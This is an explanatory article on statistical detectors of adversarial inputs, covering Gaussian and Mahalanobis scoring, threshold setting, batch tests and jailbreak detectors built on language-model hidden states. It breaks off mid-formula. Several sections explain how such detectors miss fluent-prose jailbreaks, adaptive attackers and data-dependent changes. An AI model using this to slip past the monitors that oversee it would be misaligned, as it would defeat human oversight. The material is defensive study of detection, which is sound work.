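# Distributional assumptions in the statistical detection of adversarial inputs

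## What does a statistical detector test, and where does it assume a distribution?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong or forbidden output. Statistical detection is one defence, in which the defender builds a probabilistic description of ordinary inputs, measures how far each new input departs from it, and holds back those that depart too far. It is used for image classifiers, language models and the sensor readings of control systems. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) class it as an inference-stage defence, applied after training, when the defender controls only what goes into the model.

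Nobody knows the clean distribution, which is the true distribution of inputs when there is no attack. The defender has only a finite set of clean examples and fits a distribution that is easy to work with, most often a Gaussian, to them. This fitted distribution is the surrogate, and any difference between it and the clean distribution is a mismatch. How much a mismatch matters depends on where the detector uses the surrogate.

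### Two examples of an attack

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits. One of their methods changed an average of about 20 of the 784 pixels in an image, and a person would still read the original digit.

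An attacker targeting a language model changes text. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the adversarial suffix, a string of characters that the attacker searches for and adds to the end of a request for objectionable content to make the model comply. Prompts that get past a model's refusals, in this or any other way, are called jailbreaks.

### The test and its two errors

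Detection fits the form of a standard hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the input comes from the clean distribution and the alternative is that someone has attacked it. Not every detector has this form. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, distinguish detectors by whether they have an explicit no-attack hypothesis and by whether they learn from examples of attacks. They cite a detector trained on attacks that did well on those attacks but poorly on unfamiliar ones. This is the main reason to model clean data alone, since the defender has plenty of it and does not know what the next attack will be.

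The detector computes a score *s*(*x*) for each input *x*, by convention larger for more unusual inputs, and flags *x* when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a clean input, and detection power is the probability that it flags an attacked one. Raising *t* lowers both. Detection power means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every input has perfect power.

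Rates can hide how the counts fall out. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, consider 1,000 queries of which 1% are attacked, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose in addition that the detector has a power of 80%. The expected counts, rounded, are these:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Attacked | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

The detector catches most of the attacks, but only 8 of the 58 inputs it flags are attacks. Where attacks are rare, a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate well below the share of attacked inputs, so its threshold must be far out in the tail of the clean scores. Surrogates tend to be least trustworthy there, because few clean examples fall in the tail to check them against.

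The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use, it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. For example, a detector that catches no attacks at false-alarm rates below 5% and all of them at higher rates has an AUC of 0.95, but it gives no protection to a defender who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1%.

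An AUC below 0.5 means that attacked inputs look *more* ordinary than clean ones. This can happen with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, which some defenders use to score prompts. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), the AUC of the perplexity score ranged from about 0.10 to 0.97 across a set of hand-written jailbreak templates, and the templates at the two extremes were variants of the same trick. Changing the threshold cannot fix an AUC of 0.10, and reversing the score would make it fail on the other template.

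### One input or a batch

A detector can also test whether a batch of recent inputs, rather than a single input, comes from the clean distribution. In an early attempt, Grosse and colleagues (2017) used a kernel two-sample test, which compares two sets of data without assuming a parametric form for either. At a 5% significance level, the test usually needed between 10 and 100 adversarial inputs to detect an attack with confidence, and it could not identify which inputs were adversarial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tried the test on a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector. The test missed the attack even with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

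Later batch tests do better, but their power still depends on batch size. Zhou and colleagues report that a kernel test on features taken from inside a classifier has a power of 59% with batches of 20 attacked images, 78% with 50 and 91% with 100. Real traffic also mixes attacked inputs with clean ones. When one image in ten was attacked, the power of their own, more sensitive test rose from 65% at a batch size of 50 to 96% at 1,000. When one in a hundred was attacked, it stayed below 10% at every size they tried, barely above the false-alarm rate.

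Batch testing also means that false alarms are counted per batch rather than per input. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 clean queries produce about 50 false alarms when tested individually, but an average of one when tested in batches of 50, and that alarm flags all 50 inputs in the batch. Someone then has to find which inputs, if any, were attacked. When users send inputs one at a time, *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) proposes queuing them until they form a batch, which delays the answer.

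Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not prove that the inputs are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues state that their test is for equal distributions, so a harmless change in the data can trigger it. They ran the test's two components on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and these flagged about 8% and 10% of the batches. Similarly, a test on single inputs can flag a photograph that is unusual but has not been attacked.

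### Where a distribution enters

A detector's score formula, its threshold, and the defender's claim about attacks can each depend on an assumed distribution.

The distributional assumption enters most obviously through the score. If the surrogate is a Gaussian, the natural score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the mean, scaled by the fitted covariance. A score derived from another surrogate would rank the same inputs differently.

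The defender can set the threshold in two ways. If the data are Gaussian with known mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and a table gives the value that 5% of clean inputs exceed. Alternatively, the defender can avoid assuming a Gaussian at this step by computing the score on a calibration set (clean examples not used to fit the surrogate) and taking the value that 5% of those examples exceed. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which presents a detector for models that take both images and text, uses the second method on clean development images, with a target of 2%.

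Claims about attacks are easier to overlook because they often go unstated. A detector that flags improbable inputs has power only if adversarial inputs fall where clean data are rare. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) identifies this as the premise of perplexity filters and finds that it fails for jailbreaks written in fluent prose. Other claims are stated as theorems. *Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) derives how large a change an attacker can make to Gaussian data without any test being able to detect it. The core of the argument can be illustrated with a single number. If the clean value *x* comes from a Gaussian centred at zero, an attacker can replace it with −*x* without changing the distribution, so no test can tell the two apart. This argument depends on the distribution being symmetric about zero, because if clean values were always positive, a test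 could detect the change of sign every time.

A detector can be wrong in one of these places and right in another. For example, the clean values of a single feature might form two tight clusters of equal size, around −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A defender who fits one Gaussian to them gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.04, and uses the distance from 0 as the score. The surrogate is badly wrong because its density is highest in the gap between the clusters, where there are practically no clean data.

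If the threshold comes from a large calibration set, the false-alarm rate is still correct. About 5% of clean values lie further than 3.82 from zero, so the defender puts the threshold there, and about 5% of future clean inputs will exceed it. This holds even for a poorly chosen score, as long as future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. But a poorly chosen score can leave the detector with no power. Suppose attacked inputs land between −1 and 1. Their scores are lower than almost any clean score, so the detector flags none of them. A score based on the distance to the nearer cluster, with its threshold set for the same 5% of false alarms, would flag them all.

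If the defender had also used the Gaussian to set the threshold, the cut-off would have been 1.96 standard deviations, or 5.96. Fewer than one clean input in a hundred million lies that far out, so the false alarm rate would have been practically zero instead of the intended 5%. The detector would also have had less power against attacks that push the feature outwards.

Conversely, a Gaussian assumption can rank inputs correctly but set the wrong threshold. If the clean feature follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a single peak, like the Gaussian, but has heavier tails, distance from the mean still ranks inputs exactly as the true density would. But for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the Gaussian threshold is 3.29 standard deviations, and a Laplace variable falls further than that from its mean about 0.95% of the time, nearly ten times as often as intended.

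The failure in the two-cluster example also occurs with real data. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that estimates how densely clean training data surround an input in the last hidden layer of a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated most attacked images as more normal than the originals, even though the attacker had not tried to make this happen.

### What the attacker knows

That last detail matters because a detector's power depends on the attacker. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type and how it was trained but not its parameters, and one who knows it completely. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and takes it into account, and can search for an input that both fools the model and keeps the score below the threshold. Papers now commonly report results against such attackers. *Learning to Verify* (2026), for instance,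 fixes an image detector's false-alarm rate at 5% and measures its power against attacks optimised to lower the detector's score.

That standard is open to dispute. Miller and colleagues think it plausible that an attacker knows the classifier fully, but less plausible that the attacker also knows every detector deployed beside it. NIST gives the usual reason for assuming full knowledge, which is to test a system against the worst case. A defender can reasonably want to measure power against both an unaware attacker, to see whether the score detects anything at all, and an adaptive one, to see how much of that power remains once the attacker knows the detector.

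Attackers also differ in whether they know the clean sample. Mendelson and colleagues call an attacker who must choose a change before seeing the data an outsider, and one who sees the data first an insider. Only the insider, or data-dependent attacker, can replace *x* with −*x*, because the size of that change depends on *x*. An outsider can only add the same amount whatever the value of *x*, and a large shift is detectable. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, notes that much of the classical theory of detection in Gaussian data concerns outsiders, and that letting the attacker see the sample can make detection substantially harder.

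Most attacks on image classifiers are of the harder, data-dependent kind, because the attacker computes a change to suit a particular photograph. This is true even if the attacker has never heard of the detector. The mathematical definition of the insider is stricter still. Mendelson and colleagues describe a test by its acceptance region, the set of inputs it accepts as clean. For illustration, they require that a clean sample fall in the region with probability at least 0.9, and that the probability that at least one permitted change would move the sample into the region be at most 0.1. The second condition counts every sample for which some change would work, whether or not a real attacker would find it. A test that meets this condition therefore also holds against an adaptive attacker, provided the clean data follow the distribution used to compute the probabilities.

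## How is a stand-in for the clean distribution built?

Few detectors fit a distribution directly to pixels or words, because photographs and sentences vary in too many ways for a simple density to describe. Most use features instead, which are the numbers a neural network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the defender can record the numbers at any layer. Each clean input run through the network gives one point, and the surrogate is a distribution fitted to these points.

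### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave the construction from which many later detectors start. It needs a trained classifier and the labelled examples that trained it. Write *f*(*x*) for the vector of features of an input *x*. The defender first averages the features of the *N*ₖ training examples in each class *k*:

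μₖ = (1/*N*ₖ) ∑ *f*(*x*ᵢ), summing over the examples of class *k*

The defender then subtracts from every example the mean of its own class, and pools what remains from all the classes into a single covariance matrix:

*S* = (1/*N*) ∑ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − μₖ)(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − μₖ)ᵀ, summing over all *N* examples, with *k* the class of *x*ᵢ

The diagonal of *S* holds the variance of each feature around its class mean, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The score of a new input is its smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean:

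*s*(*x*) = minₖ (*f*(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μₖ)

If each class is Gaussian with its own mean and the shared covariance *S*, the squared distance to a class mean equals −2 times the log of that class's density, plus a constant. A high score therefore means the input is improbable under every class.

A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose a classifier has two classes and two features, with four training examples per class. Those of class A have features (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and those of class B have (13, 3), (7, −3), (11, −1) and (9, 1). The class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the deviations from them are the same in both classes. The first feature's squared deviations average (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and so do the second's. The products of the two deviations average (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. So *S* has 5s on its diagonal and 4s off it, and after inverting it,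 the squared distance of a point that deviates from a class mean by (*a*, *b*) is

(5*a*² − 8*ab* + 5*b*²)/9

Four new inputs then score as follows:

| Features | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.89 | 52 | 0.89 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | 23.6 | 8 |
| (5, 0) | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| (10, 0) | 55.6 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from A's mean by ordinary distance, but their scores differ by a factor of nine because the two features rise and fall together in the clean data, and only (2, −2) breaks that pattern. If the Gaussian were exact, about 5% of clean inputs would have a squared Mahalanobis distance from their own class mean greater than −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99. With this threshold, the detector flags (2, −2) and passes (2, 2).

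An attacker might start with an image of class A and try to make the classifier label it B. If the change moves the features just to the boundary between the classes, at (5, 0), the detector flags the image because neither class has data there. But the score is zero if the features reach B's mean. The detector has no access to the original image, so it can catch attacks that stop between the clusters but not those that reach the middle of the wrong one.

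### Why a Gaussian?

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian by the form of the classifier. The last step of most classifiers, called softmax, gives class *k* a probability proportional to exp(*w*ₖᵀ*f*(*x*) + *b*ₖ), where *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are learned weights. Now suppose the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and a share πₖ of the inputs belongs to class *k*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class *k* given the features is proportional to πₖ exp(−½(*f*(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*f*(*x*) − μₖ)). Expanding the square gives a term −½*f*(*x*)ᵀ*S*⁻¹*f*(*x*) that is the same for every class and cancels. The remaining exponent is linear in the features, so the result is a softmax with *w*ₖ = *S*⁻¹μₖ and *b*ₖ = −½μₖᵀ*S*⁻¹μₖ + ln πₖ. From this, Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

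The derivation shows that Gaussian class densities lead to a softmax classifier, but it doesn't show the converse. A softmax classifier depends only on the ratios between class densities, so multiplying every density by the same function of the features leaves the classifier unchanged. That multiplication can, however, give the densities almost any shape, and the detector needs the densities. A supporting experiment has the same limitation. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, matched the accuracy of softmax, but that accuracy depends on which class is nearest, not on how near it is.

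In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and the two digits formed clusters with visibly different covariances. They also point out that the softmax argument applies at most to the network's final layer, but detectors often use inner layers too.

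The stronger argument for the Gaussian is convenience. The defender needs only the means and the covariance, which can be computed without iterative training. With 512 features, scoring an input takes roughly 260,000 multiplications per class, far fewer than the network itself performs. The chi-squared distribution gives the threshold in closed form. However, Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, find that the features of some widely used image models are neither Gaussian nor equal in covariance across classes.

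### From one score to a working detector

The full detector of Lee and colleagues computes a distance-based score at several layers. Before computing each score, it changes the image slightly to reduce its distance to the nearest class. They found that this step helps separate ordinary inputs from abnormal ones. The detector then takes a weighted sum of the scores, with one weight for each layer.

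These additions improved detection in a test where the abnormal inputs were photographs of house numbers, which the network had not been trained on. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the plain Gaussian score from the final features caught 54.5% of the photographs, and the complete detector caught 96.4%.

The layer weights also change what kind of detector it is. For adversarial inputs, Lee and colleagues learned them by logistic regression on clean and attacked images, so the finished detector is not a model of clean data alone. They tested how much it relies on having seen the right attack by learning the weights only from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that changes the image in one step. The AUCs below are for ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10:

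| Attack | Weights learned from the same attack | Weights learned from FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM, which repeats small steps | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool, which seeks the nearest class boundary | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner, which trades size against success | 0.958 | 0.939 |

Most of the performance carries over, except against DeepFool. The drop for DeepFool was even larger on house-number images, from 0.957 to 0.722. So even when the Gaussians are fitted only to clean data, the detector can depend on a particular attack through how it combines its scores.

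### Other shapes

The most direct way to relax the model is to give each class its own covariance. Mahalanobis distance alone is then no longer the right score, because the distance to each class is measured in that class's own units. Suppose there is one feature, and class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while class B has mean 12 and standard deviation 10. An input at 2 is two standard deviations from A's mean and one from B's, so Mahalanobis distance assigns it to B. But B spreads its probability over a much wider range, so the density at 2 is higher under A (about 0.054) than under B (about 0.024). Ahuja and colleagues therefore score inputs by the full log-likelihood, which includes the log-determinant of each covariance.

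A Gaussian mixture describes each class as a weighted sum of several Gaussians, which suits data that lie on a curve or in separate clumps. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with points around the edge of an ellipse, where a single Gaussian peaks in the empty middle and a mixture of ten follows the edge. Expectation-maximisation fits the mixture by alternately estimating which component each example came from and re-estimating the components. Ahuja and colleagues choose the number of components using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

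They compared how well the three models detected FGSM attacks, one layer at a time. On handwritten digits, the AUC at the innermost of three layers was 0.63 with a shared covariance and 0.92 with either separate covariances or mixtures. At the output layer the three were much closer, at 0.84, 0.86 and 0.87. On CIFAR-10, the AUC at the innermost layer rose from 0.81 to 0.88 for one network and hardly rose for another. Most of the improvement came from dropping the shared covariance, and the mixture added little.

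Other surrogates address a specific flaw in the Gaussian assumption. Many networks pass features through ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, while a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values. *When Not to Classify* (2017) takes logarithms of such features before fitting a Gaussian mixture, which gives a log-normal mixture on the original scale. It reports better detection than with mixtures fitted to the raw features.

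A defender can also choose the surrogate first and train the network so that its features fit it. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) trains the features towards a mixture with one Gaussian per class. The detector flags an input if its features lie too far from the mean of its predicted class, with thresholds set to flag 1% of clean examples. This method requires control over the network's training, which a defender who adds a detector to an existing model does not have.

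Normalizing flows are a more flexible family. A flow is an invertible function *h*, usually a chain of small neural networks, that maps the features *u* to a vector *z* = *h*(*u*) intended to follow a standard Gaussian. The density of the features is then

log *p*(*u*) = log φ(*h*(*u*)) + log |det ∂*h*/∂*u*|

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and the last term corrects for how much *h* stretches or squeezes space. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, prove that if *h* is linear, the best fit is the Gaussian with the sample mean and covariance. Their flow starts from that Gaussian and adds non-linear steps that initially do nothing, so training only has to learn how the features depart from it. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised the share of unfamiliar photographs caught at a 5%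 false-alarm rate from 56.7% to 77.5%. They did not test it on attacks. A flow is still a parametric surrogate, with many more parameters to estimate from the same clean data.

### Too many features, too few examples

A covariance matrix for *d* features has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 131,328 for 512 features. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a separate covariance matrix for each class would have rank at most 499, and the examples would not vary in some directions. Such a matrix has no inverse, so the score is undefined. Pooling the classes gives 50,000 examples for one matrix, which is a statistical reason to share a covariance even if the classes have different covariances. Mixtures make the shortage of examples worse because each component needs its own covariance.

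One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the clean data do not vary. This makes the score computable, but an input can then differ from the clean data by any amount in those directions without raising its score.

Another is to reduce the number of features first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. Ahuja and colleagues kept enough of them to retain 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions and made the more general models usable. But the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to the directions with the least clean variation, which PCA discards. In the two-feature example, the variance is 9 along the diagonal on which the features rise together and 1 across it, so keeping only the first direction retains 90% of the variance. The point (2, −2) deviates only in the discarded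 direction, so its score would fall from 8 to 0.

Shrinkage is a gentler method that keeps every direction and adds a positive constant λ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, so that no direction has a variance near zero and the inverse always exists. In the example, λ = 1 raises the two variances to 10 and 2. The score of (2, −2) drops from 8 to 4, and that of (2, 2) from 0.89 to 0.8. The detector can still separate the two points, but the ratio between their scores falls from nine to five. The Ledoit–Wolf method, a widely used version, mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix and estimates the best proportion from the data.

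The numerical problem can be severe in text classifiers. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied attacks that swap a few words of a film review or news item to change how a language model classifies it. They fit a Gaussian to 768 features for each class, a form they assumed "for simplicity". Some of the fitted covariances had variances as small as 10⁻¹² in certain directions. A deviation of only 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance, so rounding and sampling errors can dominate the score.

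Their detector deals with this in two steps. It first cuts the features to 100 with kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can follow curved patterns. It then fits the Gaussian with the minimum covariance determinant method, because they saw outliers in the clean data, and outliers shift the estimated means and inflate the covariances. The method looks for the subset of examples, here slightly over half, whose covariance has the smallest determinant, and estimates the Gaussian from that subset.

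At a false-alarm rate of 10%, for one attack on the language model BERT, detection power on long film reviews rose from 86% with the ordinary Gaussian fit to 96% with kernel PCA, and adding the robust estimate barely changed it. On short review sentences, power was 33% with the ordinary fit, 61% with kernel PCA and 66% with the robust estimate added. The robust estimate helped more for a different attack and model on news items, where it raised power from 78% to 89%. Reducing the features usually gave the largest gains. By using the robust estimate, Yoo and colleagues also partly concede that the surrogate is wrong, since they suggest that the true distribution may have thicker tails than a Gaussian. Fitting the core of the distribution describes typical inputs better but does not model those tails.

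### Scoring the response to noise

A detector can also model how the classifier's output changes when someone disturbs the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an image and watch the log-odds, which are the differences between the raw scores (logits) of two classes. If the classifier predicts class *y*, the log-odds of another class *z* are *f*_z(*x*) − *f*_y(*x*), where *f*_y and *f*_z now stand for the two logits. Noise η changes them by

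*g*(*x*, η) = [*f*_z(*x* + η) − *f*_y(*x* + η)] − [*f*_z(*x*) − *f*_y(*x*)]

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the defender standardises this change separately for each pair, using its mean and standard deviation on clean training images. The pair's score is the standardised change averaged over many draws of noise. The detector flags the image if the score for any alternative class *z* reaches the threshold for that pair.

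Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier answers "dog", with logits of 5 for dog and 3 for cat. The log-odds of cat against dog are −2. When noise is added to the picture, they average −0.5, a change of 1.5. If real pictures of dogs show a mean change of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised score is 3.25, which is high enough to suggest that the picture was altered and that the original was a cat.

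This stand-in makes a weaker assumption about clean data than a Gaussian density does, because it uses only a mean and a standard deviation for each pair of classes. Roth and colleagues used held-out clean and attacked images to choose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while flagging fewer than 1% of clean images. The method's main assumption is that an adversarial change is finely tuned to one image, so that noise partly undoes it and pushes the log-odds back towards the true class.

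The paper's three propositions do not bound the test's false-alarm rate or its power, although the abstract says the paper gives conditions under which the test is guaranteed to be effective. The first shows that if an attacker could change the features directly, within a set of allowed changes that is closed under orthogonal projection, an optimal change would point along the difference between the weight vectors of the wrong class and the true one. The second shows that any change that succeeds in switching the class has a non-negative component in that direction. The third gives a condition under which an attacker who can change only the image can bring the features closer to their target with a small enough step, computed from the network's derivatives. None of the propositions involves noise. Roth and colleagues conjecture that adversarial changes are fragile under noise and support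 this with experiments. They leave open whether any criterion could certify that a given model is protected.

In experiments, the test worked well against attackers who ignored the detector. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of attacked images and flagged 0.2% of clean ones with the best network. With the weakest, it caught 93.8% and flagged 1.4%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it caught at least 99.6% of attacked images with all five networks. However, it needs much more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, since the full version runs the network on 256 noisy copies of each image for every type and strength of noise.

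### Gaussians inside language models

Jailbreak detectors now apply the same constructions to hidden states, the features that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) monitor the model while it writes its reply. Their reason is that a disguised request can look much like a harmless one, but the hidden states drift towards those of openly malicious requests once the model begins to comply.

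One detector uses 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. At each of eight selected layers, it reduces the hidden states to 64 dimensions with PCA and fits one Gaussian to the benign instructions and another to the malicious ones, with shrinkage applied to both covariances. During the reply, the score at each layer is the hidden state's distance to the benign mean minus its distance to the malicious mean. The detector smooths this score over recent tokens and averages it across layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, the detector passes the partial reply to a language model, which either stops the reply or lets it continue.

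With squared distances, this difference is twice the log of the ratio of the malicious to the benign density, up to a constant. The score thus measures which of the two populations a hidden state resembles more, not whether it is unusual. Liu and colleagues also fit the Gaussians to instructions but apply them to replies, a mismatch that is there by design. They set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign replies, which was meant to hold false alarms to 0.5%. But when they removed the judging model, false alarms on benign test prompts rose by about 18 percentage points. Many of these prompts were safe questions chosen to sound dangerous, and a long reply offers many chances to cross the threshold.

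*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) also fits two Gaussians but uses them differently. It proposes a replacement for JBShield, an earlier jailbreak detector, and uses far fewer features. Previous research had found that a single direction in a model's hidden states largely governs its tendency to refuse. This direction can be estimated as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. The detector measures the cosine of the angle between this direction and the hidden state for each of the last five prompt tokens at three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt.

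The detector estimates a mean and a Ledoit–Wolf covariance for each of two groups, 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. Its score is the smaller of an input's Mahalanobis distances to the two groups, as in Lee and colleagues. The detector therefore looks for prompts that resemble neither group, and it counts an openly harmful prompt as clean because the model can be expected to refuse it. The two-feature example shows the difference from TrajGuard. If A is the benign group and B the malicious one, an input at (5, 0) is equally far from both. The difference between its squared distances is zero, which is no evidence either way, but both squared distances are 13.9, well above the threshold of 5.99.

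Shrinkage is useful here even though examples outnumber features, because a covariance matrix for 15 features has 120 distinct entries and each group supplies only 100 prompts. The small sample also affects the threshold. Derya and Sunar set it at the 95th percentile of the scores of the prompts they used to fit the Gaussians, and a fitted Gaussian matches those prompts better than new ones. If the data were Gaussian and no shrinkage were used, the squared distance to a group's mean would average just under 15 for the 100 prompts used in the fit and about 18 for new prompts from the same group. The threshold will therefore tend to flag more than 5% of new clean prompts, even when the surrogate has exactly the right shape.

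## Do real features follow the Gaussian model, and does it matter if they do not?

Neural network features are usually not Gaussian, yet a Gaussian detector often works well on them. It can also perform poorly on features that are exactly Gaussian. The detector's performance therefore depends only partly on how well the Gaussian model fits, and only some kinds of misfit harm detection.

Most of the evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, on which the Mahalanobis detector is usually tested. These inputs are unfamiliar but unaltered, such as a photograph of an object that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Findings about clean features apply directly to attacks, because the defender fits the same surrogate to the same clean data in both cases. However, an attacker can choose where the features land, so the results on detection power may not carry over.

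### Checking the shape

The simplest checks test one feature at a time. The Shapiro–Wilk test compares the sorted values of a sample with those expected from a Gaussian, and its statistic *W* is close to 1 when they agree. *Igeood* (2022) averaged *W* over the features and classes of an image network and found values close to 1 in the hidden layers. It took this as support for the Gaussian model, although the fit sometimes failed in the last block. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) ran the test on a digit classifier's logits for the true class. *W* lay between 0.983 and 0.998, but with 5,000 values per digit, the test rejected the Gaussian for all ten digits.

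These results are compatible. *W* reflects the size of the departure from normality, but whether the test rejects normality also depends on the sample size, and with a large enough sample it will reject even when the departure is too small to matter. A defender with thousands of clean images should expect a rejection, which is little evidence about whether the detector will work.

Checking features one at a time also cannot show that they are jointly Gaussian. As *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) points out, one non-Gaussian feature rules out a joint Gaussian, but features can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, let *x* be Gaussian with mean zero, and let *y* equal *x* or −*x* on the toss of a coin. Both are Gaussian, but *x* + *y* is exactly zero half the time, which is impossible if the pair is jointly Gaussian.

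A joint check compares the quantiles of clean examples' squared Mahalanobis distances with those of the chi-squared distribution. A poor fit shows in the spread and tail of the distances. It does not show in their average, because on the data used to fit the model, the average squared distance from each example to its own class mean always equals the number of features, whatever the shape of the data. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) uses this check to show that its training method, which pushes features into Gaussian clusters, cuts the average gap between the two sets of quantiles by more than half.

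Published results differ on which layers a Gaussian fits best. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) found that features in convolutional networks, a common type of image model, have long upper tails that a Weibull distribution describes better than a Gaussian. These tails lengthened from the input towards the output. They also found pairs of features that tend to be extremely large together. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) reports the opposite trend, with Gaussians suitable just before the output and worse in earlier layers. Because the results differ, a defender has to check the fit for the layer and network in use.

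### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein asked why the Mahalanobis detector does well on some image models and badly on others that classify just as accurately. They looked for the departures from its assumptions that make it fail, testing separately whether the features of each class are Gaussian and whether every class has the same covariance.

For the first assumption they used the norm, or length, of the feature vector. If the features are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance *S*, the squared norm has mean tr(*S*) + ‖μ‖² and variance

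∑ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ)

where λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction and μᵢ is the component of the mean along it. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds how often the squared norm strays far from its mean. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for instance, the squared norm averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the norm stays within a few per cent of 32.

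The norm of a Gaussian sample is less predictable if a few directions hold most of the variance, so simulating from the fitted Gaussians gives better evidence. Müller and Hein did this for one model, SwinV2-B, and compared the norms of the samples with those of the real features. The simulated norms varied little, while the real ones varied far more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails.

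They also drew quantile–quantile (QQ) plots, which plot the quantiles of the data against those of a Gaussian and give a straight line if the two agree. With class means subtracted, the features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3 had much heavier tails than a Gaussian in all three directions plotted. The features of a vision transformer (ViT) trained with the augreg recipe came close to the line.

These plots pool all the classes, however, so they cannot show which of the two assumptions fails. If every class were Gaussian, but half had a variance of 0.5 and half 1.5, the pooled variance would be 1, and about 0.7% of values would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian. The heavy-tailed norms within classes are better evidence against the first assumption, that each class is Gaussian.

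For the second assumption, Müller and Hein measured how far each class's covariance *S*ₖ is from the shared one. They computed the matrix

*A* = *S*^(−1/2) (*S*ₖ − *S*) *S*^(−1/2)

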